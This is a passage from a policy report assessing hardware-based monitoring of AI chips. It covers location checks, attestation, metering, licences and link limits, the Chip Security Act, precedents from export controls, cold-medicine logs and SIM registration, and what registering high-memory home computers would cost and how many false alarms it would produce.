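They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Signal-delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This result is strong if the model is right, but nobody knows how much smuggling occurs, and Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much location checks would deter. He also says that signal-delay checks have serious limitations. The researchers recommend using inspections as a supplement, especially to follow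 up on suspicious results.

Their comparison does not apply to homes, because it measures success by the number of chips found outside their intended location. A privately owned desktop has no approved location, and its owner can legally move it to another house. An inspector could search its disk for model files, which a signal-delay check cannot detect, but would have to enter someone's home to do so.

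### Proving which machine and software are present

Remote attestation lets someone verify facts about a computer remotely. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a secure part of the chip and certifies the matching public key. When the computer starts, each piece of software checks or records the next one's fingerprint before running it. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file produces a different number. A remote server sends a random number, and the secure hardware signs it together with the recorded fingerprints. The random number stops the owner from replaying an old answer.

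The H100 can do this, but Nvidia designed the feature to protect cloud customers' data, not to check the owner. Ansari cites a finding that the chip's protections do not stop physical attacks on the graphics processor. At the time of the research Ansari reviewed, the protections also did not cover jobs that used several chips.

Consumer machines have had similar hardware for years. Current Macs contain a Secure Enclave, and most recent Windows PCs have a Trusted Platform Module. These components can prove a lot about the machine, but much less about a model running on it.

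| Claim | Could a Mac or PC prove it? |
|---|---|
| This is a particular, genuine machine | Yes |
| It started with an approved operating system | Often, if the owner cooperates |
| An approved program loaded a particular model | Only with new software that records the model's fingerprint and that the owner cannot alter |
| The machine has not run any other model | No, unless protected hardware accounts for everything it has done |
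| The owner used the model for a lawful purpose | No |

At 5 GB per second, a computer could fingerprint the 493 GB 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open in under two minutes. But quantizing the model again, or fine-tuning it slightly, would change the fingerprint, so users could get around a ban on listed fingerprints by altering one parameter. A rule that allowed only approved fingerprints would block every private fine-tune, including harmless ones.

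Attestation works better when the owner wants to prove something. A clinic could show a patient that it had processed a record with a particular model on its own computer. The patient would still have to trust that the clinic had not also sent the record elsewhere.

Ansari thinks Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a newer kind of secure hardware, could help monitor models on devices outside data centres. However, researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier technology for protecting programs from a computer's owner, and systematic tests have also found flaws in Arm's older TrustZone systems. Home users would have plenty of time to try such attacks on their own machines.

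### Metering use

A usage meter counts the operations a chip performs, signs the total and reports it. It must keep the count when the power is off, or the owner could reset it by unplugging the computer. If a job uses several chips, the meters must also avoid counting the same work twice.

Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest reuses the H100's existing performance counters for arithmetic, memory traffic and power. These counters were built for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers this design the weakest against a dishonest owner.

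Another design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be larger, because protection against electrical attacks also takes up space.

The third design, FlexHEG, places a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that erases its secrets if somebody breaks in. The separate processor would be easier to protect, but all the chip's data would pass through it, and nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the chip.

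Consumer graphics processors also have performance counters, which programmers use to speed up their software. A manufacturer would have to protect them before an authority could rely on them. Even a perfect count of operations would say little about home AI. If four Mac Studios wrote with Muse Spark Open at Apple's measured speed all year, they would perform

36.73 × 2 × 42 billion × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP,

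a hundred-thousandth of the EU's training threshold. A single M3 Ultra rendering film effects at full speed would perform as many in about six weeks.

A meter for memory traffic would be more informative, because decode reads a lot from memory and does relatively little arithmetic. Software can also try to recognise AI work from several measurements at once. Ansari reports that classifiers using data from a cooperative computing centre identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Recognising inference on home computers would be a different task. A classifier that wrongly flagged only 5 percent of 70 million American computers would still produce 3.5 million false alarms, and the correct alarms would mostly identify people using AI legally.

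### Time-limited operating licences

An operating licence would make a chip depend on regular approval. An authority signs a short message that identifies the chip and allows it a set amount of computing or period of use. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence. The owner could load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip need not be online.

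To enforce licences, the chip needs a protected counter or clock, a way to recognise used licences, and a switch that the owner cannot bypass. Macs have protected keys but no such switch on the graphics processor. Apple's Activation Lock can prevent someone from setting up a stolen Mac after erasing it, which shows that a manufacturer can make a home computer's use depend on approval. But the lock applies to the whole machine and does not monitor what the owner runs on it.

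The details of the slowdown matter more for inference than for training. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND under which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1 percent of its computing performance. If that meant 1 percent of an M5 Ultra's arithmetic speed, the chip would still perform 1.4 trillion FLOP per second. Muse Spark Open needs about 84 billion operations per token, so the limit on decode would be

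1.4 trillion ÷ 84 billion ≈ 17 tokens per second.

Two unrestricted machines in a pipeline would generate about 18 tokens per second by the earlier estimate. The restricted pair might manage 9 to 17, depending on how well they could overlap arithmetic with memory reads. Prefill would slow much more, from five seconds to eight minutes for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. To stop decode, the licence would also have to restrict memory bandwidth. At 1 percent of its normal bandwidth, the Mac would need about four seconds per token, but it would also be too slow for most other work.

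Licences also give whoever issues them power over other people's computers. Ansari expects many countries to reject chips that a foreign government could disable, and one proposal would require several governments to approve important decisions. Licences for home computers would raise the same objection within a country. Anyone who stole the signing key could also issue licences to anyone.

### Limits on links between chips

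A link limit would allow fast connections, which frontier training needs, only within an approved group of chips. Each chip would identify the chips connected to it, encrypt its traffic with them, and restrict communication with everything outside the group. One proposal that Ansari discusses would cap communication outside the group at 1 GB per second.

That limit would barely affect the small Mac clusters described earlier. In a pipeline, each Mac sends the next about 16 KB per token, which would take 16 millionths of a second. Tensor parallelism on four Macs involves more data. If each machine sends a 16 KB result to the three others in each of 124 exchanges, it sends about 6 MB per token. The limit would add roughly 5 milliseconds per token and reduce Apple's measured speed from 37 to about 31 tokens per second.

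Removing RDMA would slow these clusters more. Apple added the feature in a software update and could remove it in another. By the earlier latency estimates, that would cut four Macs to about 17 tokens per second, roughly the speed of a pipeline. Owners could avoid the slowdown by not installing the update.

A limit built into a Mac would also have to distinguish other computers from the fast disks and screens that people connect to the same ports. Consumer machines have no such limit, and low-communication training makes one less useful even in data centres. The companies that trained Covenant-72B connected their groups of eight chips at an estimated 0.5 GB per second, which is below the proposed limit.

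### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed research published from 2022 to 2026 and identified 20 mechanisms, including functions in chips and administrative measures such as export controls. Ansari rated the mechanisms and based the ratings on technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to regular use. "Currently deployable" means a working system or prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. When sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious assessment.

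| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What home computers have now |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software; strong protection against tampering requires R&D | Protected keys and internet access |
| Remote attestation | Near-term with existing secure hardware; resisting determined attackers requires R&D | Proof of identity and, often, of start-up software |
| Usage metering | Requires R&D | Unprotected performance counters |
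| Operating licences in hardware | Require R&D | Locks against theft, but no licence switch |
| Link limits on the chip | Speculative | Nothing comparable |

The ratings are based on other researchers' writing, not on tests of chips. Nvidia's new requirement suggests that the rating for location checks was reasonable. Ansari's summary lists eight mechanisms as deployable now, at least in some form. All eight work through cloud companies, inspectors, trade records or legal rules, and none is a new function built into a chip.

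Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious functions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become common. If companies started at the end of 2026, these chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) based *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They concluded that hardware could support reporting a chip's work, checking how a cluster is connected, verifying location, and offline licensing, but that tamper resistance, privacy, cost and differences between chip designs needed more research. A workshop can identify such problems, but it cannot show that a particular design works.

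Like Sastry and colleagues, they would focus on frontier developers rather than small users. But they also suggested a commercial use for monitoring consumer chips. Some customers buy gaming cards in bulk and link them to train AI, which violates Nvidia's terms of service. Monitoring might help Nvidia steer these customers to its more expensive data-centre products. Nvidia would then have its own reason to distinguish AI training from gaming, but little reason to care about someone running one model at home.

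How secure a mechanism must be depends on who is likely to attack it. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look mainly for software flaws, better-funded groups to use electrical attacks with commercially available equipment, and governments to be able to alter individual chips in specialist laboratories. The most difficult attacks are too slow to repeat on thousands of chips, so a mechanism can still be useful if tampering costs more than compliance or leaves evidence that an inspector can find.

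This reasoning is less helpful for homes. A person who wants to run one model needs to defeat the mechanism on only one or two machines, and nobody will inspect those machines for damage. If somebody publishes a software flaw, people without expertise can use it too.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to find smuggled AI chips. In June 2026, U.S. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers chips, computers and other products in the main export-control categories for AI hardware and related encryption products. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for these products when companies export them or move them within or between foreign countries.

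The mechanism need not be on the chip. Commerce could accept regular inspections, statements from a trusted American company that it still controls the chips, signal-delay checks, or another method that reliably shows the chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. It could choose different methods for different regions and companies. The law would give Commerce 210 days to report on the options, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported product's location and user.

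In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, objects that inspections would be "periodic" and not necessarily random, so owners could move chips before an inspector arrived. The criticism of the wording is fair, but Commerce could still require surprise visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the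 magazine's request for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's own software supports it, at least for location checks in data centres.

The bill is now close to becoming law. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the chip measures to the final version (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott's was the last approval needed for three bills: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which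 restricts exports of chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, the final text was expected within days.

Huizenga's version covers no consumer products because, like the AI OVERWATCH Act, it excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres. It also excludes everything inside the United States. Commerce would have to keep updating the definition to cover only data-centre products, so adding the Mac Studio or DGX Spark would require a new law. The bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Congress is considering the mechanism that engineers consider most ready, but only for exported data-centre chips.

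### Existing machines, offline use and owners' software

A government that wanted on-chip checks in homes would first have to deal with the machines people already own. A manufacturer cannot add protected circuits to a finished chip. It could add a weaker check through an operating system or firmware update, but owners could refuse the update, and anyone trying to avoid the check could buy an older computer second-hand. If the first Macs with a built-in licence switch went on sale in 2030 and people kept their previous machines for eight years, some without the switch would still be in use in 2038. The old machines would become less useful as models grew, but they could still run every model that runs on them today.

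Location checks and most reporting do not work on an offline machine. If a home computer stops responding, its owner may have switched it off, gone on holiday, changed internet provider or disconnected it deliberately. Data centres run all the time, so it is more suspicious when one stops responding. Huizenga's text allows a reasonable time to repair a failed check before anyone has to report it, but applying the same rule to homes would produce many pointless reports. Operating licences would solve this by making an offline machine stop when its allowance ran out, but they would also stop machines belonging to people with unreliable internet or no interest in AI.

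Owners can also change their software. Programs such as llama.cpp and MLX are open source, so a user can delete any check the developers add. A check in the operating system would be harder to remove, but Mac and PC owners can lower the security settings and install another system. To prevent this, manufacturers would have to allow only approved software, as Apple largely does on the iPhone. Programmers and scientists, who are among the main buyers of high-memory machines, would object strongly.

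A check in the graphics processor would not depend on the operating system, but it would have to detect a forbidden use from the calculations alone. In 2021, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, but the limit did not last.

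## Precedents and the cost of extending monitoring to homes

A national register of high-memory computers would probably cost the United States between $25 million and $300 million over five years. The government could afford that, but earlier attempts to control consumer goods suggest the register would achieve little for the money. The United States had to raise its export limits on fast computers almost a thousandfold in ten years to keep up with the market. When governments required shops to log sales of cold medicine or phone companies to register SIM cards, people who wanted to hide their purchases got others to buy for them.

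### Export limits and the Power Mac G4

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers, because they could help other countries design weapons. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and, from 1996, sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies were in tier 1, and countries such as Iran and North Korea were in tier 4. Most of the argument was about tier 3, some 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the limits for these countries changed.

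| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about once a year. In 2004 new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many home machines would have exceeded the civilian limit of 1996.

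The best-known case is Apple's Power Mac G4, released on 31 August 1999. The 450 MHz model rated 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* It was an ordinary consumer product, selling for $2,499 the following February (Apple, 2000). In its advertising, Apple wrongly claimed that the government had classed the machine as a weapon.

Civilian buyers in tier 3 countries could buy the Power Mac G4 if the exporter notified the government first and no agency objected within ten days. Only military buyers there needed a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the episode as a ban on sales, but the rule was milder for most customers.

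Four weeks before the Mac's launch, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) called computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS, a range that included the Mac, "uncontrollable" because they were so widely available. But Congress required a wait of about 180 days before the notification level could rise, so the Mac stayed above that level for almost five months.

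### Clusters and the change of measure

Raising the limits did not solve the problem of clusters. In December 2000 Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), judged the whole system ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. It includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, said the skills to build clusters were available worldwide, although running a cluster was harder than building one. Geerling also found his cluster of four Macs harder to run than to build.

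The government also had trouble checking where licensed machines went. In January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that were by then too slow to fall under the controls. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe 16 IBM computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Sun computer that turned up at a Chinese military institute. Those buyers were large institutions at known addresses, whereas an authority that monitored homes would be looking for individuals.

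In 2006 the United States and its partners replaced MTOPS altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula could not separate cheap commodity machines from specialised supercomputers. The new score was

weighted speed = trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weight,

with a weight of 0.9 for vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other machines. The limit was 0.75, so an ordinary cluster could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second without a licence. The bureau chose a level that acknowledged the clusters China had already built, and it expected less trouble for people with personal computers.

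Congress's auditors at GAO criticized how easily the limits could be changed. *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again failed to give Congress the full justification the law required.

The 2006 solution would not work for AI. The old formula overstated the performance of cheap chips partly because it counted operations on low-precision numbers, which those chips did well, so officials stopped counting those operations. Language models use the same operations, so a rule about AI has to count them.

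A limit on memory might last longer than a limit on speed, at least while the shortage keeps large memories expensive, but changes in the models would still make it out of date. Puri found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score has been falling quickly, so a fixed memory limit would fail to cover more capable models each year even if nobody bought a bigger computer.

Clustering would also be a problem again. A limit of 256 GB per machine would not cover a Framework Desktop with 192 GB, but four of them together have 768 GB, more than enough to hold the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open. One idea that GAO collected in 2000 was to raise the export limit to whatever level people could reach by clustering uncontrolled machines. The same rule for memory would exempt every desktop on sale.

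### Logged sales of cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in common cold medicines and the main ingredient in illegally made methamphetamine. In 2004, American states began requiring customers to show identification and pharmacists to record each sale. A federal law in 2006 set daily and monthly limits on how much each person could buy.

The rules seemed to work at first. Police found 24,155 meth labs, dump sites and stores of equipment in 2004 and 6,951 in 2007, a fall of 71 percent, according to figures quoted in *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* (Hosier, 2013). By 2010 the number had more than doubled, to 15,314.

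GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) attributes the rebound mainly to two changes. Producers had learned to make the drug in small batches, and they had begun to recruit groups of people who each bought the legal amount at several shops. Some states linked their shops' logs in an electronic system that the medicine's manufacturers paid for. The system blocked individuals from buying too much and helped the police investigate and prosecute. But it did not reduce the number of labs, because every member of a buying group stayed within the limit.

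Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Meth lab incidents then fell in both states, and GAO concluded that the rule appeared to have contributed. The burden on honest buyers is disputed. An industry-backed study, described in Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013), predicted that a national prescription rule would cut use of the medicine by 83 percent and that about 60 million people would leave their colds and allergies untreated. GAO had too little data to judge the overall effect on consumers, but it found no large increase in doctors' workload.

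Computers are harder to control this way than meth ingredients. A drug producer has to keep buying the ingredient, which gives the authorities repeated chances to notice, while someone running a language model can use the same computer for years. Police also find meth labs because the labs catch fire and leave toxic waste, so GAO could use the number of labs found to measure whether the rules worked. No comparable count exists for harmful uses of AI at home.

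A permit to buy a high-memory computer would be the equivalent of a prescription. It might reduce misuse more than a log would, but someone would have to decide which film editors and programmers qualified.

### Registered SIM cards

Many countries require people to show identification to buy a prepaid SIM card. Governments usually justify this as a way to fight crime and terrorism. The mobile operators' trade association, GSMA (2013), found no evidence that registration reduced crime, and its *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* still reports none. Operators have a reason to be sceptical because they have to carry out the checks, and a lack of evidence does not prove that registration has no effect.

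Mexico introduced SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes in question. Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* quotes this finding and adds that a criminal can ask somebody else to buy the card. GSMA also warns of a black market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards.

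Honest people pay part of the price. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* points out that poor people and undocumented migrants often lack the papers to register, and that operators may pass on their costs to customers. Governments have not drawn a common lesson from this. Mauritius withdrew its requirement in December 2024, while Argentina, India and several others introduced or strengthened biometric checks, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*

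SIM cards should be easier to police than computers, because a network operator can make a card useless by disconnecting it, whereas a Mac Studio can run a downloaded model without a network.

### What three schemes would cost

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for monitoring home computers. The one below covers five years in the United States and applies to new machines with at least 256 GB of unified memory. It compares three schemes:

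- a register, in which the buyer reports each machine and each change of owner;
- identity checks, in which shops and second-hand dealers verify and log each customer;
- a reporting function, built into the machine, that tells an authority how somebody is using it.

Most of the inputs are guesses, because Apple does not publish sales of high-memory machines and no agency has planned such a programme. The registration time comes from the 1999 export rule, in which the Bureau of Export Administration estimated 40 to 45 minutes for each application and another 12 minutes for keeping records.

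| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines covered each year | 20,000 | 200,000 | Assumption |
| Share resold each year | 5% | 15% | Assumption |
| Machines sold before the scheme starts | 20,000 | 100,000 | Assumption |
| One registration | 52 minutes at $40 an hour | 57 minutes at $80 an hour | Time from the 1999 rule, wages assumed |
| One identity check | 10 minutes at $40 an hour | 30 minutes at $80 an hour | Assumption |
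| Staff for the register | 15 | 150 | Assumption |
| Staff for identity checks | 10 | 100 | Assumption |
| Staff for the reporting function | 30 | 300 | Assumption |
| Yearly cost of each employee | $150,000 | $200,000 | Assumption |
| Database, over five years | $10 million | $50 million | Assumption |
| Developing the reporting function | $20 million | $200 million | Assumption |
| Running the function, per machine per year | $2 | $20 | Assumption |

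In the low case, people buy 100,000 new machines in five years. On average 50,000 are in use, and owners resell 5 percent of them each year, which adds 12,500 sales. The register therefore costs

112,500 registrations × $35 + 15 staff × $150,000 × 5 years + $10 million ≈ $25 million.

The other totals follow in the same way.

| Five-year cost | Register | Identity checks | Reporting function |
|---|---|---|---|
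| Registrations, checks or running costs | $4–105 million | $1–55 million | $0.5–50 million |
| Staff | $11–150 million | $8–100 million | $23–300 million |
| Database | $10–50 million | $10–50 million | $10–50 million |
| Development | — | — | $20–200 million |
| **Total** | **$25–305 million** | **$18–205 million** | **$53–600 million** |
| Per new machine | $250–305 | $180–205 | $530–600 |

If passed on to buyers, these costs would add 2 to 6 percent to the price of a $10,799 Mac Studio. Staff make up 40 to 50 percent of every total, so the estimate depends heavily on how seriously the authority enforces the rule. In both register cases, each employee oversees about 6,700 machines. If the authority hired 150 people to oversee only 100,000 machines, the cost would rise to roughly $1,300 per machine.

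None of the three schemes would cover machines already in private hands. If new sales are low and the existing stock is at the high end of the estimates, a register would cover only half of all high-memory machines after five years. Extending it to older machines would be cheap, at $1–8 million, if every owner came forward, but the owners most important to monitor have the strongest reason not to register.

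Resale would also make the records less accurate. If half of all resales went unreported, up to 6 percent of entries in the register would have the wrong owner after five years in the low case, and up to 19 percent in the high case.

A reporting function could avoid some of these gaps, because the machine would keep reporting no matter who owned it. GAO listed the problems with this idea in 2000, when experts suggested tagging exported computers and monitoring them remotely. The owner would have to cooperate and could tamper with the device, customers would object on privacy grounds, and monitoring would not show what the computer was being used for. Today's machines present much the same obstacles, such as offline use and replaceable software. The hardware would also take years to develop and spread, so the five years in this estimate would begin in the 2030s.

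The choice of 256 GB matters more than any other assumption. Puri's simulated campaigns would all fit on ordinary PCs, so a scheme to prevent them would have to include the 20 million or more American PCs with Nvidia RTX cards. Registering 20 million machines once would cost $0.7–1.5 billion in people's time alone.

### False alarms

Suppose that 200,000 people own covered machines and that 20 of them plan serious harm. A reporting function detects all 20 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many dangerous owners there are. The function would flag

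20 + 0.01 × 199,980 ≈ 2,020 people,

about 2,000 of them innocent. An investigator who picked one of the flagged owners at random would have a 1 percent chance of having found a dangerous one.

More accurate software would help, but for half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent, or one innocent owner in 10,000. The classifiers in Ansari's review, at 95 percent accuracy, fell far short of that.

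One round of 2,020 alarms would be manageable, costing $1.5–8 million if each took an investigator 10 to 40 hours. But a reporting function would run continuously. If it tested every machine once a month and its mistakes were independent, it would flag more than 11 percent of innocent owners in a year, or almost 23,000 people. Fewer people would be flagged if the same owners set off the alarm each time, but they would be investigated repeatedly for legal work. Following up a year of monthly alarms would take between 110 and 450 full-time investigators, compared with the 30 to 300 in the cost estimate.

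Monitoring would also disproportionately flag safety researchers and security companies. The researchers remove a model's safeguards to study what it does without them, and the companies use models to look for software flaws, so on a meter both would look a lot like the people the authority wanted to find.

### Privacy, legal and business costs

People often run AI at home or in the office to keep their work private. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, gives examples from medicine and law. Researchers have used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports, and a record of a lawyer's prompts on someone else's server could compromise client confidentiality. Other people run AI locally to avoid a provider's price rises, political restrictions or surveillance. A reporting function would take away much of what these buyers paid for.

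A register would reveal less, but it would still list the names and addresses of people with expensive computers. Burglars would find it useful, and so would a government trying to identify activists who could work without a cloud provider. The authority would have to protect the register for as long as the machines lasted.

American constitutional law protects the home especially strongly against searches, so a device that reports from inside it without a warrant would probably face a legal challenge. Fighting the case through the appeal courts might cost the government $1–10 million, though this figure is also a guess. That is small compared with the other costs, but if the government lost, it would have spent the rest for nothing.

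The paperwork would be a minor burden for a small firm, since registering ten machines would take about nine hours and cost $350 to $760. Delays and uncertainty would matter more. A laboratory that needed approval before lending a computer to another university might stop lending, and a start-up might rent cloud servers even when its customers wanted their data kept on site.

A register would deter some people from buying. If it deterred one buyer in ten, sellers would lose $108 million in sales over five years in the low case and $1.1 billion in the high case, assuming $10,799 per machine. The lost sales would be about four times the cost of the register, although the buyers could still spend that money on something else.

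### Acting before a model is published

A model's developer is much easier to find than its users. Before publishing the parameters, a developer can test whether the model helps people attack computer networks or make weapons, and withhold it if it does. That one decision affects every copy. A regulator would have to deal with perhaps a few dozen companies instead of 100,000 or more machines.

This approach has serious weaknesses. Users can remove safety training after release, so the useful safeguard is the decision whether to publish a model. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and an American or European rule would not stop their developers from publishing them. No one can recall a model that has already been published.

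Sokhansanj suggests other measures for models that people run themselves. These include tools that record where content came from, safer software environments that users can configure, and protection from liability for those who act responsibly. Such measures would mostly help people who want to behave well. A fraudster can leave out the label that marks a video as AI-generated, but a bank or newspaper could still use labels to confirm that a recording is genuine.

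### Whistleblowers and other human sources

The *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. The Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), but the House still had to approve it. Informants would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, and credible reports would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days. Fines would also fund the programme, so Congress would not have to provide new money.

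Rewards for informants could be very large. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. A fine of $100 million would earn an informant $10–30 million, and a network of that size needs drivers, accountants and warehouse staff, any of whom might report it for the reward. A person with a Mac Studio at home has no staff to report them, and any fine would be too small to fund a large reward.

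*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system, with six largely independent layers, for checking whether countries keep to an agreement on AI. Three layers rely on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

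The hardware layers still need a lot of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around them until then. The human layers need little new technology and could start much sooner. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The proposals draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has tried the full system.

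Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller users. They also want to detect large decentralised collections of chips, which could one day include a volunteer training run. Covenant-72B, which used at least 160 chips in a full round, would have been too small, but a run ten or twenty times larger might qualify. The organisers of such a run and its dozens of participants would be possible informants.

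Of the six layers, only intelligence work could plausibly reach one person at home. That would mean ordinary policing: a tip from a relative, an undercover officer in an online forum, or a warrant to search a suspect's computer. These methods start with a reason to suspect somebody, so they avoid the 2,000 false alarms but miss anyone who keeps quiet.

### Defending against the harm itself

Other measures make an attack less likely to succeed, whatever computer the attacker uses. Frauds like the one against Ubiquiti would be much harder if a second employee had to call a known number before any large payment, whether a criminal or a language model wrote the emails. Software companies can also shorten the delay between publishing a security fix and delivering it to users, which made the Firefox attacks possible.

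Defences of this kind also work against attackers who use hosted chatbots, foreign computers or no AI at all, and they don't require a list of computer owners. However, the costs fall on many separate organisations, and small ones often neglect such precautions. Some harms also have no good defence. For example, a person cannot prevent a deepfake nude of themselves with better security, and would depend on websites to remove the images and on the police to find whoever made them.

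### The case for trying anyway

A supporter of registration could fairly argue that it would be cheap. At the low estimate, a register would pay for itself by preventing one $46 million fraud like Ubiquiti's in five years, and at the high estimate it would need to prevent only seven such frauds. It would not have to stop everyone to be useful. The number of meth labs fell 71 percent after the first controls on cold medicine, and a rule that deters careless or impulsive people for three years has some value. The electronic logs also helped police solve crimes that the controls had failed to prevent.

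A register would also be easier to start now, while few people own these machines, the memory shortage is holding back sales, and three companies design nearly all of the chips. A government that waited until 2030 might have to find millions of older computers. One that started now could begin with the largest machines, collect only names and serial numbers, and require a warrant for any search of the register. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for their own scheme, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

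The frauds in this argument do not require a high-memory machine. The register can therefore help only against harms that need more memory than an ordinary PC has, and so far nobody has documented one. On Epoch AI's index, the models that need a 256 GB Mac score barely higher than those that fit on a gaming card. The case for the register would be much stronger if tests found a dangerous ability that only the largest open models had. Even then, the register would be useful only until smaller models caught up, which in recent years has often taken a year or less.

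Investigators can also get much of the benefit of a register without creating one, by asking a court for Apple's order records once they have a suspect. A law requiring sellers to keep those records for, say, ten years would cost very little, create no central list, and give investigators nearly everything that a register of first owners could. The records would not show who had bought a machine second-hand, but a register would often be wrong about that too.
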